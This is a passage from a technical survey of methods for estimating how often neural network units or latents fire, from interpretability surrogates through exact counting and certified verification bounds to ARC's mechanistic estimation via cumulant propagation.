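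The test was not designed to check firing rates. For each latent, the positive examples were the positions where it fired most strongly, and the final evaluation used only about 50 random silent positions. A rule with no false alarms on those 50 could still be wrong on up to 6% of silent positions at 95% confidence, which is far higher than many latents' overall firing rate. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test favours recall over precision. Their sample also excluded latents that fired in fewer than 100 of 50,000 sequences, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

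Some latents depend on the absence of certain tokens. One fires at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" appears in the sequence. That token draws attention away from "://" and lowers the latent's value. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. Their paper is inconsistent about how many first-layer latents have such rules, with figures from over a quarter to over a third, but the rules become more common in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained the feature that suppresses it, so a firing rate estimate that ignores absence rules can be substantially too high.

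A rule that requires a token to be absent makes the terms of a DNF formula longer, because each term must exclude that token at every position. A rule that counts tokens increases the number of terms. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few counting rules, including one in which a first-layer latent tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times. If a latent fired only when a word appeared at least 5 times in 64 tokens, its DNF formula would need C(64, 5), or about 7.6 million, terms.

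In the first layer, skip-grams, absence rules and counting rules all approximate a single condition. Fix the current token, and let sᵢ be the attention score of the token at position i. Let vᵢ be the value the latent would take, before its bias b, if that token received all the attention. The attention weights are proportional to e^(sᵢ) and sum to 1, so the latent fires exactly when

Σ e^(sᵢ) × (vᵢ + b) > 0.

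Each token in the context adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on that token and its position, so the latent's firing set is a halfspace. If the tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's artificial text, the knapsack approach still works, using one table for each possible current token and no DNF formula. In later layers, the vector at each position depends on the tokens before it, so the contributions are no longer independent.

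### Networks trained to have few connections

If many small weights make formulas long, another option is to train networks without them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and for each task removed as many units as possible while keeping the model accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

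Sparsity limits the size of a neuron's formula when the formula is written in terms of the neuron's immediate inputs. A threshold on d binary inputs never needs more than C(d, d/2) terms, which is 6 for four inputs and 252 for ten. But the formula can grow quickly when each input is itself a threshold on earlier units and has to be expanded. For example, a unit that fires only when four separate "2 of 4" conditions hold needs 6⁴, or 1,296, terms. A unit that fires only when four such units are on, all with different inputs, needs about 2.8 trillion, even though no unit in this small network has more than four inputs.

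Two of the circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand show that a circuit's size is a poor guide to the length of its formula. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. On the task's inputs, the rule for choosing a double quotation mark is an OR over the positions where the string could have opened, with at most one term per position.

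The circuit that decides how to close a nested list is smaller still, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, but its formula is far longer. One attention head averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the whole context, and a second head fires if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 2% of a 256-token context, the circuit fires when at least 6 tokens are open brackets, and the formula for that condition has about 370 billion terms. If the tokens were independent, a binomial sum would give the circuit's firing rate immediately.

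Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model relies on this average. Unmatched brackets in a comment made the model treat a flat list as nested, and very long nested lists diluted the average until the model treated them as flat. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The short rule "the current list is nested" matches the circuit's apparent purpose, but it would give the wrong firing rate on text with many such cases.

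Logical formulas also require features that are either on or off. To test whether a circuit's units work this way, Gao and colleagues replaced each unit's value with one of two constants. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Some units carry information in the size of their values, including one in the bracket circuit that takes three distinct values, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Allowing more non-zero weights made the circuits larger but generally made this replacement work better, so the training that gives the smallest circuits doesn't also give the most nearly binary features.

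The circuits describe behaviour on one task, while a firing rate usually concerns all text. The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the string circuit's main units and the rest of the network, and any of the others could affect how often those units fire on other text. Gao and colleagues found that some units keep the same meaning across all the training text and others do not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But explaining a weight is not enough to determine when a unit fires, because that depends on how all of the unit's inputs add up.

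Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace the largest models. The group has begun linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using learned maps between the two models' activations. In two tests, changing one unit of the sparse model and mapping that change to the ordinary model shifted the ordinary model's prediction in the expected direction. A formula for the sparse unit would still be only a surrogate for what the ordinary model computes, and a firing rate estimated from it could be off by as much as the rate at which the two disagree.

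## Exact counts and certified bounds on small networks

Analyzing the network directly avoids the error that a surrogate rule introduces. If a network has few input variables or very simple units, some methods can count the inputs that fire a component, or give an interval that is certain to contain its firing rate. Most of these methods come from research on checking whether a network's output is safe. The computation they need usually rises steeply with the number of input variables.

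### Turning a network into a formula

A binarized network has weights of +1 or −1, and each of its hidden units outputs only +1 or −1. Each hidden unit is on when at least c of a list of literals are true. The bias and any rescaling constants only change c. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces NPAQ, a tool that writes a binarized network as a CNF formula and passes it to an approximate counter based on hashing.

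A CNF formula for the 8-of-20 unit needs 77,520 clauses if its only variables are the features, but extra variables make it much shorter. Let c(i, j) stand for "at least j of the first i features are on". This is true exactly when c(i − 1, j) is true, or when feature i is on and c(i − 1, j − 1) is true. Each such definition takes at most four clauses, so the whole formula needs 132 extra variables and about 500 clauses. NPAQ uses sorting circuits instead of running counts, and its formulas grow only in proportion to the size of the network.

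The shorter formula is still in CNF, because all the definitions have to hold at once. The definition "z is true exactly when a and b are both true" takes three clauses in CNF or three terms in DNF. A hundred such definitions take 300 clauses in CNF, but multiplying them out into DNF can produce 3^100 terms, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Eliminating the extra variables brings back the long formula. The Karp-Luby algorithm therefore doesn't help, and NPAQ has to use a SAT solver.

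Extra variables can also distort the count. In the running-count formula, each input fixes the value of every extra variable, so the number of solutions equals the number of firing inputs. Sorting circuits don't guarantee this. For the condition "features 1 and 3 are both on", one setting of the two features works, but the circuit's formula has two solutions because one extra variable can take either value. NPAQ avoids the problem by counting each setting of the input variables once, however many solutions contain it.

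If F inputs fire the component, NPAQ's estimate r satisfies

Pr[F/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)F] ≥ 1 − δ.

With the default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, however small that count is.

### Why exact counting is hard for networks

Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for binarized networks. Like the ReLU construction in the previous section, their proof turns any CNF formula into a two-layer network whose final unit fires only when every clause holds. Counting that unit's firings would therefore solve CNF counting. (The published proof gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, which would change the count, but this is easy to fix by letting clauses share inputs.)

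The earlier limit on polynomial-time estimates with a small relative error applies to binarized networks too. NPAQ's guarantee doesn't contradict it, because the SAT solver can take exponential time.

### NPAQ in practice

The tests covered 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. The networks' inputs were either handwritten digits reduced to 100 black-and-white pixels or census records coded as 66 bits. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems, each within 24 hours on one processor core. Of the 31 failures, 27 came from the largest architecture.

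Three of the problems were to estimate how often changing a person's recorded gender, race or marital status would raise the network's prediction of their income above $50,000. Each took 16 to 20 minutes at the default settings, but 8 to 22 hours at a higher precision of 10% error with 95% confidence. The reported counts imply that in each case the event happens on at least one in 800 possible inputs, so plain sampling would reach the same accuracy with under a million runs, which would take seconds on a network this small.

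NPAQ should have an advantage when firings are far rarer, because its running time did not noticeably depend on the size of the count. The paper has little direct evidence of this, since the rates in its tests of image networks ranged from 0.15% to 70%.

### Decision diagrams

Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues describe as compilation, is to convert the formula into a form that makes counting easy. One such form is the ordered binary decision diagram. Each node tests one feature and has one branch for on and one for off. Every path tests features in the same order and ends at "fires" or "does not fire". The compiler merges two nodes if the remaining features would have the same effect from either one.

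For the 8-of-20 unit, only the number of features tested and the number found on matter. The diagram therefore needs just 104 nodes. Counting takes one pass from the ends back to the start. The "fires" end has value 1 and the other end has value 0. A node that tests feature i, which is on with probability qᵢ, has the value

(1 − qᵢ) × (value of the off branch) + qᵢ × (value of the on branch).

The value at the start of the diagram is the firing rate, 0.0004156. If each feature's probability rises to 0.2, a second pass through the same diagram gives a rate of 0.032. The method is essentially the dynamic programming from the previous section, but a decision diagram can represent any function of the features, not only a count.

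The size of the diagram depends on how much information it must store about the inputs already tested. For a single binarized unit, a running count is enough, so 100 inputs need at most 2,550 nodes. A second-layer unit may require a running count for every first-layer unit. After 50 of the 100 inputs have been tested, there are 2^50, or about 10¹⁵, possible combinations of values, and in the worst case few of them can be merged.

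The size of the diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a circuit fires when both features in at least one of ten pairs are on. Testing the two features of each pair one after the other gives a diagram with 20 nodes, but testing the first feature of every pair before any of the second features gives one with 2,046.

Other compiled forms don't require a fixed variable order. In decomposable negation normal form, an AND may join only parts that share no variables, so their probabilities multiply when the features are independent. If the alternatives in every OR also exclude one another, their probabilities add, and counting takes one pass, as it does with decision diagrams. These forms can be smaller than decision diagrams, but no compiler can quickly produce a small one for every network unless #P-hard counting can also be done quickly.

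### Dividing the input space

Networks with ordinary real-valued weights and inputs need a different approach, called branch and bound. It divides the input space into regions and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the component's value, before thresholding, in each region. If the lower bound is above the firing threshold, the component always fires there. If the upper bound is below it, the component never fires there. Otherwise the region is undecided, and the algorithm splits it and tries again. At any point,

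total probability of always-firing regions ≤ p ≤ 1 − total probability of never-firing regions.

For the 8-of-20 unit, fixing features one at a time produces the regions. A region is always-firing once 8 features are fixed on and never-firing once 13 are fixed off. The table shows how the bounds tighten.

| Features fixed | Undecided regions | Lower bound, per 10,000 | Upper bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
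| 12 | 3,302 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 9,893 | 0.17 | 4,154 |
| 16 | 25,636 | 0.61 | 684 |
| 18 | 50,388 | 1.73 | 64 |
| 19 | 50,388 | 2.73 | 17 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.16 |

Branch and bound ends with 125,970 regions where the unit always fires and 77,520 where it never fires. These are, respectively, the number of terms in the unit's shortest DNF and the number of clauses in its shortest CNF. The decision diagram is far smaller because it merges regions that have the same count, while branch and bound treats each one separately.

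Splitting the most probable undecided region first suits common events better than rare ones. On this unit, it would split every region with six or fewer features on before any region with seven. The lower bound would stay at exactly zero for the first 77,519 of the 203,489 splits, while the upper bound fell to 17 in 10,000.

Bounding the value is easy for one neuron and harder for several layers. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range for each unit from layer to layer but ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If one unit outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2. CROWN, a more precise method, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input, so the x terms in this example cancel. It still has to approximate any ReLU that may be on or off within the region, and looser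 bounds leave more regions undecided.

### Intervals for real networks

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines CROWN with this kind of splitting in an algorithm called PV. PV processes many regions in parallel, starting with the most probable, and gives a valid interval whenever the user stops it. The paper proves that the interval shrinks to the true rate if the component's value has zero probability of equalling the threshold. The proof doesn't cover the splitting rule used in the experiments, but it does cover a close variant that performs about as well.

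*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) covers the special case of uniformly distributed inputs. It defines the problem of counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property and proves that this problem is #P-complete. It also gives an exact method and a faster randomised one with a provable probabilistic bound. ProVe_SLR is a later exact counter for the same problem.

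Boetius and colleagues compared PV with ProVe_SLR on three networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 units. The table shows how often each one violates a safety property.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
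| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All three intervals are less than 0.7 percentage points wide after an hour, but for the rarest event the upper limit is still almost twice the true rate. Plain sampling would estimate that rate to within 10%, at 95% confidence, with about 740,000 runs. PV needs more computation, but its bounds are guaranteed with no chance of sampling error, although the current version does not account for rounding errors. The comparison understates PV's speed because PV ran on an old desktop without a graphics processor, while the times for exact counting come from more powerful hardware.

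Running time seems to depend more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. In a test on census data, Boetius and colleagues checked whether small networks predicted high incomes at similar rates for men and women. With ten neurons and up to seven inputs, PV finished in under 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it took more than an hour. With four inputs, enlarging the network to as many as 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time. This may not generalise, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple functions.

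The newest method, from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), chooses its splits differently. It samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, then fits regression trees to those samples to divide the space. Like PV, it refines the regions according to their probability and returns a guaranteed range. For a rare component, the difficulty would be finding the boundary.

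### Splitting on hidden units

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, far too many to split one by one. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden units instead. It chooses a ReLU that could be either on or off and creates a branch for each case. That ReLU is linear within each branch, so the bounds on later units become tighter. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear there, and the lower and upper bounds on the branch's probability are equal.

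The branches are polytopes instead of boxes, which makes their probabilities hard to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by random sampling, so in practice their answers hold with high confidence (above 99.99% in nearly all cases) but not with certainty. Sampling also works poorly for rare events, since a branch with a tiny probability may receive no samples.

The experiments tested whether a network's output stays correct with probability at least 95% when small Gaussian noise is added to an input. The table shows the share of cases each method settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the result of the better of its two versions.

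| Network | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP benchmark | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| Colour photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

Splitting on hidden units scales better to many inputs, while PV does better on some networks with very few inputs. But the 95% threshold makes these problems much easier than measuring a rare firing rate, because a network can pass with a failure rate of 5%, which is 120 times the firing rate of the 8-of-20 unit.

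### Internal units and input distributions

All these methods can measure an internal unit as well as an output. The researcher removes everything after the unit and treats its value before thresholding as the network's output, which usually makes the problem easier because there are fewer layers. A latent with a fixed threshold adds only one more linear step. PV also accepts minimums and maximums, so it can bound how often all the units in a circuit are on, which happens when the smallest of their margins above threshold is positive.

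Thresholds need care when values are discrete. PV counts a value of exactly zero as meeting the condition, and with the original bias of −7, the 8-of-20 unit's value is zero when 7 features are on, so PV would converge to 23.9 in 10,000 instead of 4.2. Changing the bias to −7.5 fixes this.

NPAQ can also compare two networks and count the inputs on which their outputs differ. If the second network is a copy of the first with one unit held at a constant value, this count gives the unit's rate of use as measured by that ablation. The count accounts for other units that take over when this one is fixed.

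The methods differ in the input distributions they accept.

| Method | Input distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPAQ | Uniform bits, optionally limited to inputs that meet a stated condition | Estimate within a chosen factor, with a chosen probability |
| Decision diagram | Independent bits with any probabilities | Exact rate |
| ProVe_SLR | Uniform | Exact rate |
| PV | Any distribution with a formula for the probability of a box | Guaranteed interval |
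| BaB-prob | General in principle, tested with Gaussian noise | Interval, with high confidence in practice |

PV's condition covers independent features, mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on a few others. It also covers correlated Gaussian inputs, because an extra linear layer can produce them from independent Gaussians. It doesn't cover natural text, whose distribution has no formula of this kind.

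Baluta and colleagues left non-uniform distributions for future work, but the earlier trick of replacing each feature with a formula over fair bits can handle them. With ten bits per feature, the 8-of-20 unit would have 200 input bits. The closest available probability to 0.1 is 102/1,024, which would make the firing rate about 3% too low.

How often a network gives some output on uniform inputs can differ greatly from how often it does so on real data. Baluta and colleagues studied image networks that an attacker had trained to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern of pixels appeared. In one network, the pattern produced that label on 77.7% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible images containing it. Most possible images look like random noise, so the second figure is a very poor measure of how well the attack works on handwritten digits.

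## Estimating a firing rate from the weights

Exact counting and certified bounds take more computation as the number of inputs grows. A researcher who can accept an uncertain answer can use less computation by starting from a description of the input distribution, such as the mean and variance of each feature. The researcher uses the weights to calculate how the first layer changes that description, then repeats this layer by layer until reaching the component. This gives a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the weights and the description of the inputs without running the network or assuming that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. Each step discards some detail to keep the description short, so the estimate is accurate only if the discarded detail didn't matter.

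### Multiplying probabilities

The crudest description treats events as independent. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that has done much of the recent work on mechanistic estimates, gives an example. An event happens only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the event has probability (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

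The same calculation can go badly wrong when the conditions are correlated. Suppose two units have normally distributed values with mean zero, and each fires when its value is positive. Each fires half the time, so independence predicts that both fire on a quarter of inputs. If the values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the correct answer is

Pr[both fire] = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 1/3 at ρ = 0.5.

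That error is modest, but it grows quickly as the units fire less often. If each unit fires only when its value is more than 3 standard deviations above its mean, it fires on 1.35 inputs in 1,000. If the units were independent, both would fire on 1.8 inputs in a million. With the same correlation of 0.5, both fire on 82 in a million, about 45 times as many.

### Carrying means and covariances forward

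Mean propagation applies the independence assumption to a whole network:

1. Start with the mean and variance of each input.
2. Combine the means using the weights. Treat the inputs as uncorrelated, so that a unit's variance is the sum of each squared weight times the variance of that input.
3. Treat each unit's value as normal, and calculate its mean and variance after the ReLU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. At the component, the estimated firing rate is 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ), where t is the threshold and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its value.

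In step 3, if a unit's value has mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU, its mean afterwards is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the normal density. ARC's version saves memory by keeping one average variance per layer.

Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of every pair of units. Passing covariances through the weights is exact, but passing them through the ReLU requires an approximation. A common one multiplies the covariance of two units by the average slope of each unit's activation function. For a ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the unit is on, so the calculation uses estimated firing rates at every layer.

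The approximation is most accurate when correlations are small and firing is common. In the example with ρ = 0.5, it predicts that both units fire on 33.0% of inputs when the threshold is zero, close to the correct 33.3%. When the threshold is 3 standard deviations, it predicts 12 inputs in a million, while the correct number is 82.

Even exact covariances may not be enough, because a ReLU's output isn't normal. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), where x is a standard normal input, and a second-layer unit adds the two and fires when the sum exceeds 2. The sum is the absolute value of x, so the true rate is 4.6%. Fitting a normal curve to the sum gives 7.3% if the two units are treated as independent and 2.3% if their exact covariance is used. The second estimate is too low because the sum has a longer upper tail than the normal curve.

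### Cumulants

The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second is its variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution's. All cumulants after the second are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe what a normal fit leaves out. Joint cumulants extend this to groups of variables, and covariance is the second-order joint cumulant. In the absolute-value example, correcting the normal fit with the third cumulant raises the estimate from 2.3% to 5.0%.

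For a sum of independent inputs, cumulants are easy to calculate. The rth cumulant of the sum is

κᵣ = Σ wᵢʳ × κᵣ(xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on input xᵢ. Each feature of the 8-of-20 unit has first to fourth cumulants of 0.1, 0.09, 0.072 and 0.0414. All 20 weights are 1, so the number of features on has cumulants of 2, 1.8, 1.44 and 0.828.

An Edgeworth expansion turns cumulants into a probability by adding corrections to the normal curve. Let z be the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations, s = κ₃/κ₂^1.5 and k = κ₄/κ₂². Then

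p ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + φ(z) × [s(z² − 1)/6 + k(z³ − 3z)/24 + s²(z⁵ − 10z³ + 15z)/72].

The first term in the brackets corrects for skew, and the other two make up the next correction. With the cut-off at 7.5, as in the earlier normal fit, z is 4.10, s is 0.596 and k is 0.256. The table also shows versions of the unit that fire less often.

| Features needed | True rate | Normal fit | With the skew correction | With both corrections |
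|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With both corrections, the estimate for the 8-of-20 unit is 8% too high, but the estimate for the unit that needs 12 features is still about 140 times too low. More corrections don't always help. The next one raises the estimate for the 8-of-20 unit to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 33% too high.

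A dynamic-programming table gives this unit's exact firing rate, so cumulants are unnecessary here, but they can also be propagated through later layers, where no such table exists.

### A whole layer firing together

Some circuits count as active only when all of their units are on. For k first-layer ReLU units without biases, that happens when the input lies in k halfspaces at once. The arcsine formula gives the probability of this for two units, but no general closed formula exists for large k.

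ARC has a mechanistic method for the case where the inputs are normal and the weight vectors point in random directions. Let hᵢ(x) be 1 if unit i is on and 0 otherwise. All the units are on when the product h₁(x)h₂(x)…h_k(x) equals 1, so the firing rate is the average of that product. The algorithm builds up an approximation to it:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current approximation by the next hᵢ.
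3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that fits it best on average over the inputs.
4. After the last unit, report the exact average of the polynomial.

The degree d depends on the computing budget. To compete with N samples on inputs of dimension n, the algorithm uses the largest d for which n^d is at most N. For n = 100 and N = 1,000,000, it uses cubic polynomials, which have 176,851 coefficients.

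The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains how to choose what to keep in step 3. Details of the current function matter only if the remaining conditions could interact with them. Those conditions come from a known distribution, so the algorithm can calculate which details are likely to affect the final average most and drop the rest.

The same method works on random 3-CNF formulas, in which each clause is an OR of three randomly chosen literals. A clause with three different variables holds on 7/8 of uniform inputs, so if we treat the clauses as independent, we estimate that 100 clauses all hold with probability (7/8)^100, or 1.6 in a million. The polynomial then corrects for the variables that clauses in a particular formula share.

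This is consistent with the earlier hardness result for CNF formulas, because ARC's method only has to be accurate on average over random formulas, and its benchmark is the squared error of sampling.

ARC says its methods for halfspaces and 3-CNF match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, but the details are in working notes rather than a finished paper. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) showed a halfspace experiment in which the method's error fell slightly faster than sampling's as the budget grew. He warned that the plot counted one polynomial term as one sample, although a term takes more computation.

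### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest results so far are for deeper networks and come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Wu and colleagues give each layer n units, draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and use standard normal inputs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output.

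The method uses cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to joint cumulants up to a chosen order K. The inputs have variances of 1, and all their other cumulants are zero. At each layer, the method computes the effect of the weights on the cumulants exactly and approximates the effect of the activation function with a truncated series.

Truncating the series everywhere leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The error comes from each unit's covariance with itself, which is its variance and doesn't shrink with width either. Truncation does little harm for pairs of different units, because their covariances in a wide random network are only about 1/√n. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately. For K = 2, they compute each unit's variance exactly under the normal approximation and use the truncated series only for pairs of different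 units. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one summary number from the next order up. In a test without these two changes, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

The paper proves two theorems about the squared error, averaged over random weights, for networks with a fixed number of layers. Sampling reaches a squared error of about ε² with 1/ε² runs, each taking about n² operations, so its total time is proportional to n²/ε². Under the first theorem, cumulant propagation can match this time up to a constant factor. Under the second, a version with more compact storage takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, when ε² is at most about 1/n². Both proofs require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe the results extend to more general functions.

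Their experiments used ReLU and compared the estimated average outputs with averages over 2³⁴ (17 billion) samples. At width 256, the compact versions matched sampling's squared error with about 1,000 times less computation for 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also had trouble with narrow networks, where raising K could increase the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth.

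These savings are in arithmetic operations. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, partly because it spends most of its time on a small, inefficiently written part of the calculation. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

### Rare firings in random networks

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when a unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the unit's firing rate. The networks again had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

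With that many runs, plain sampling is of little use for rates much below 1 in 5,695. For a rate p and N runs, its squared error is about p/N, while an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for rates 100 times below 1/N, or about 1.8 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well, roughly 1,100 times the computation. Cumulant propagation continued to beat all the alternatives tested until rates were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. At still lower rates, no method tested did much better than estimating zero.

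Using the third cumulant as well worked better than just fitting a normal curve to sampled values, and calculating that cumulant from the weights worked better than estimating it from samples. Wu and colleagues did not include importance sampling or multilevel splitting in this comparison. Those methods are the natural competitors at such rates, especially since they need a known input distribution and the inputs here were normal.

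### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, if it receives the right information about the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that works for any weights when given a suitable explanation, a string of bits no longer than a constant multiple of the weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

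- It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single run, with both averaged over a set of random questions about the network.
- It is mechanistic.

The averaging over questions is needed because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the answer. For firing rates, a question might specify which unit to measure. An explanation about as long as the weights would then have to help answer the questions about every unit.

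"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates it with a function that outputs 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs. Suppose the available argument predicts an average of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. A sampling method would report an average of 1. A mechanistic method would report 100/2ⁿ, because the argument gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. It can report 1 only if the explanation supplies such a reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), one researcher's account of the programme, adds that the method may choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the rest.

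The theorems for wide random networks prove a special case of the principle, where no explanation is needed because random weights have no hidden structure. Wu and colleagues list the problem as unsolved for very deep random networks, and for narrow ones when the required error is very small. The general principle remains a conjecture. A separate version adds that an algorithm monitoring training could find the explanation in about the time training takes.

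For rare components, matching sampling is a weak standard. An estimate of zero has a lower squared error than sampling with fewer than 1/p runs, which is about 2,400 for the 8-of-20 unit. ARC expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This is a hope about future methods that the principle doesn't imply.

### What training changes

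Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore, but training can make some of them large. Suppose units a and b are independent and each on half the time, and a third unit is on exactly when a and b agree. Every pair of units is independent, so all the covariances are zero. Covariance propagation therefore predicts that all three are on for 1/8 of inputs, but the true figure is 1/4. If the third unit is on exactly when a and b disagree, the prediction is still 1/8, but the three are never on together.

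The third-order cumulant distinguishes these cases, but a parity relation among 20 units wouldn't show up at any order below 20. Tracking every cumulant is impractical, because a layer of 256 units has 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the 2026 paper, suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order terms to track, and updating the advice after each training step.

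Estimating a firing rate from the weights is already too hard for trained models with only a few hundred parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC tried to calculate three of these models' accuracies from their weights. Accuracy, like a firing rate, is the share of inputs on which a yes/no condition holds.

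| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest model has to identify which of two numbers is smaller. Its answer should switch exactly where the numbers are equal, but two of its coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the boundary slightly. The model is wrong in the two thin wedges between the correct boundary and the tilted one. Together the wedges cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

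In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other units have many more connections, and ARC could not account for the errors its approximations introduced. It has published the model as an open challenge and says matching sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

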